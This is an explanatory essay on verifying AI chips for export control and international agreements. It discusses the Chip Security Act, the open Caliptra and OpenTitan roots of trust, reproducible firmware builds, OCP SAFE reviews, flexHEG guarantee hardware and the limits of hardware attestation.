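Supporters of the Chip Security Act mainly point to smuggling, since a chip sold legally in one country can end up in another. The chairman of the House committee on China said that the law would "make it harder to steal from us", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. The cost to the government looks small, at an estimated $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

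The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this. Compliance would also cost the chipmakers money.

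Reber's argument about built-in controls is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. A chip that signs a random number for a server doesn't have to obey any command. But the location function still needs trusted code on or beside the chip, and a foreign buyer has no way to check that the code does nothing else. A closed chip therefore can't meet Brotz's test that a device performs the agreed functions and no others. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it planned to publish the source code of an optional monitoring program for customers' servers. Buyers could then read the program, but not the firmware underneath it. The Standard reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology.

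The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By November, the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose agreement it needed approved its inclusion in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the whole package, which it has done every year for half a century. If the package passes, foreign buyers will know that American law requires chipmakers to track their chips, which will make the next dispute like the one over the H20 harder to calm.

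### Caliptra, an open block in a closed chip

Several American companies have published a design, called Caliptra, for a chip's root of trust, the part an inspector most needs to see. Manufacturers can build it into processors and AI chips. The design includes the circuit's source code (known as RTL), the read-only code and the firmware, all under a licence that lets anyone use them. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts the project, lists Google and Microsoft, for their own cloud chips, and AMD, for its server chips, as committed users. Version 2.1 of the RTL followed in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

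NVIDIA is not on that list, but it helps run the project. According to CHIPS Alliance's slides, the technical committee consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and settles major questions by a three-quarters vote. All four companies are American. China has no vote, but it could copy the design and develop its own version.

Caliptra is more useful to an inspector than NVIDIA's current arrangement, largely because it gives the chip's owner some control over the keys:

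| Key or secret | Who controls it | What it offers an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signing key | The manufacturer | Nothing, since only the manufacturer can issue firmware |
| Owner's signing key | Normally the chip's owner | Firmware needs this signature too, and the chip reports which owner key it accepted |
| Device identity | The chip derives it from a secret fused at manufacture, and the manufacturer certifies it | A way to tell chips apart, if the inspector trusts the manufacturer's certificates |
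| Field entropy | The owner has the chip fuse new random numbers after delivery | A manufacturer that kept a copy of the first secret can't imitate the chip afterwards |

Two states could give the owner's signing key to the inspector, so that the host could load only firmware that both the manufacturer and the inspector had signed. But the chip normally takes the owner's public key from the firmware file when it starts, so a host could substitute its own key. To prevent this, the states could fuse a hash of the inspector's key into the chip, or the inspector could check the key the chip reports each time it starts.

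Field entropy addresses the concern that a rival's manufacturer recorded each chip's secret before shipping it. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone who stole that original secret could forge the registration of the chip's new identity, so inspectors would want to watch the registration in person.

Caliptra's report can still be false if the rest of the chip gives it false data. In the simpler of its two modes, the chip's own start-up code hashes the next piece of firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra, which later signs it. That start-up code may be closed, and a malicious version could send the hash of clean firmware and run something else. Inspectors should insist on the newer mode, added in version 2.0 in 2025, in which Caliptra checks and hashes the firmware itself.

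The Caliptra specification doesn't cover how a manufacturer fits the Caliptra block into a chip, or attacks that open the chip's package. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, which would be 0.03 percent of the area of a chip the size of the H100. The manufacturer would still keep the design of the rest of the chip secret.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan serves the same purpose but began as a separate security chip. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that the first version, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Google expected to use it in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second version. Caliptra uses adapted versions of some OpenTitan parts.

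Google points out that anyone can buy OpenTitan from a supplier or have it made themselves. The second option matters more for a treaty because a state that distrusts Nuvoton could order the same design from another factory, which it can't do with an NVIDIA chip.

An OpenTitan chip can change owners, and a new owner doesn't have to trust the previous ones. But the first code the chip runs is fixed at manufacture, along with the public keys that code uses to check the next stage. According to OpenTitan's documentation, a new owner must therefore still trust the "Silicon Creator", the party that made the chip. Two states that ordered chips together would have to decide who held the matching private keys, or split each private key so that neither state could sign code alone.

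An open design also lets outsiders attack the finished chip with full knowledge of how it works. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, has tried to extract secrets from production chips by measuring them and to disrupt their operation with deliberate faults. Its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes chips already in servers and Chromebooks. These attacks test the chips' resistance to outsiders but provide little evidence about whether the factory added anything.

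### Rebuilding the open firmware

Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, and CHIPS Alliance's *caliptra-sw* lists only a Linux computer and a recent Rust toolchain as build requirements. The project also keeps a file of expected hashes for its frozen read-only code, which suggests that its own repeated builds of that code produce identical results. OpenTitan's developers write its chip firmware mainly in C and compile it with a packaged version of LLVM, a free compiler collection. Public build instructions make it possible to rebuild the firmware, but neither project seems to have independent rebuilders like Debian's. No outside group appears to have published a rebuild that matches the firmware in a chip on sale.

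Two states could do that work themselves, and diverse double-compiling is feasible for both toolchains. LLVM's C compiler is a C++ program that GCC can compile, so GCC could be the trusted compiler. Rust takes more work because its compiler is written in Rust. John Hodge's mrustc, an independent Rust compiler written in C++, can build certain older versions of the official one. The team would then have to build each later version with the one before it. Rust publishes a new version about every six weeks, so reaching a compiler two years newer takes about 17 more builds. Rust's compiler also relies on LLVM, so the team would have to include LLVM in the test.

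The read-only code still can't be copied out like a file. OpenTitan's hardware hashes that code at power-on and uses the result in deriving the chip's keys, but the chip is again measuring itself. The inspectors already know what the code should be, so they can photograph a chip's memory and only need to check that its bits match the ones they computed. They could do this on a random sample of chips and never use those chips again.

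Testing is also easier because the Caliptra repository contains a software simulation of the hardware. An inspector can use it to run the real firmware at home with any number of inputs and see which code runs. The developers warn that the simulation may not be perfect.

### What SAFE reviews publish

Most data-centre firmware will stay closed-source for some time. The Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) gives buyers a partial substitute for open firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, started it in 2023. Under SAFE, a manufacturer shows its source code to an approved outside firm, which reviews the code and reports its findings.

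Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the public gets a short signed report that states the scope of the review, identifies the firmware by its hash, and lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary. The manufacturer gets the detailed report, which will probably stay confidential. The manufacturer can hold back a finding, typically for up to 90 days, while it prepares a fix.

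The hash is the most valuable item for an inspector because it ties the review to one executable. But the framework's main list of review areas does not include rebuilding that executable from the reviewed source. If the reviewer skips this step, the hash may belong to a file that nobody has shown was built from that source, a problem also found at Huawei's centre in Banbury.

The manufacturer has a lot of influence over an OCP S.A.F.E. review. It picks the reviewer and negotiates the scope, and *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that nothing is published unless the manufacturer requests it. The review has no pass or fail result, although the reviewer can refuse to issue the short report if the reviewer received too little information. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer set of requirements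 that would give reviewers something definite to check against.

The most open example is the review of Caliptra. In 2023, two consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 30 person-days reviewing its read-only code, early firmware and main firmware (NCC Group, 2023). They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed before NCC Group published the full report. Finding that many in code meant to be as simple as possible is a reason to do such reviews, but also to doubt that 30 person-days were enough to find everything. The consultants were looking for mistakes, and a backdoor planted by a state would be harder to find.

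Two states could adapt SAFE without much difficulty. Each would appoint its own reviewer, and both reviewers would see the same source code, rebuild the firmware, and then sign reports with the same hash. The current rules forbid reviewers controlled by the company they audit, but a treaty would also have to deal with reviewers controlled by a government.

### Hardware that both states could trust

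Some researchers think an agreement on AI will need new hardware that no single state controls. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, and the enclosure would protect both against tampering. The guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip's activity and check it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The design would be fully open source so that every party could examine it.

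In the version that Petrie and Aarne examine most closely, the "Interlock", the guarantee processor has direct access to the AI chip's data paths, so it can monitor the chip's work without relying on reports from the chip's firmware. The closed firmware then matters much less, provided that no data can leave the chip by another route. The agreed rules could either produce evidence for inspectors or take effect automatically through signed updates.

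The proposal has large gaps, many of which it acknowledges. The hardware does not exist yet and would be difficult to build. Millions of chips already in use lack it, so an agreement would have to count, convert or retire them. Somebody must decide which chips are powerful enough to need it, and whoever can sign new rules could abuse that authority.

Reber wrote about secret controls and a manufacturer's kill switch, but his argument that a single point of control is a single point of failure also applies to a flexHEG that enforces rules. Attackers who stole the update keys could disable every chip in a country. Requiring signatures from both states would reduce this danger, but then either state could block an urgent security fix. A device that only records and reports avoids most of the problem and seems a better place to start.

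Physical attack is the other serious objection. In October 2025, researchers in the United States reported that they had put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. On an AMD server, they recovered signing keys that software was using inside a confidential virtual machine. A host state would have far more money and years of private access. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent such attacks, but nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand a state's attacks.

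In 2025, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues concluded that states shouldn't rely on any one mechanism. Of the six approaches they describe, one uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They note that many of the technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested.

The separate devices are the most similar to the two-lamp detector. A small monitor on a data centre's network cables could have a simple processor, a few thousand lines of open code and a design that both states had reviewed, and the inspector could pick units at random and take some home. Its chips could also be made with an older manufacturing process, which more countries have and which makes the chips easier to inspect under a microscope. The monitor would see secret data, so it would need an information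 barrier, and the host would have to certify it as carefully as the inspector authenticated it.
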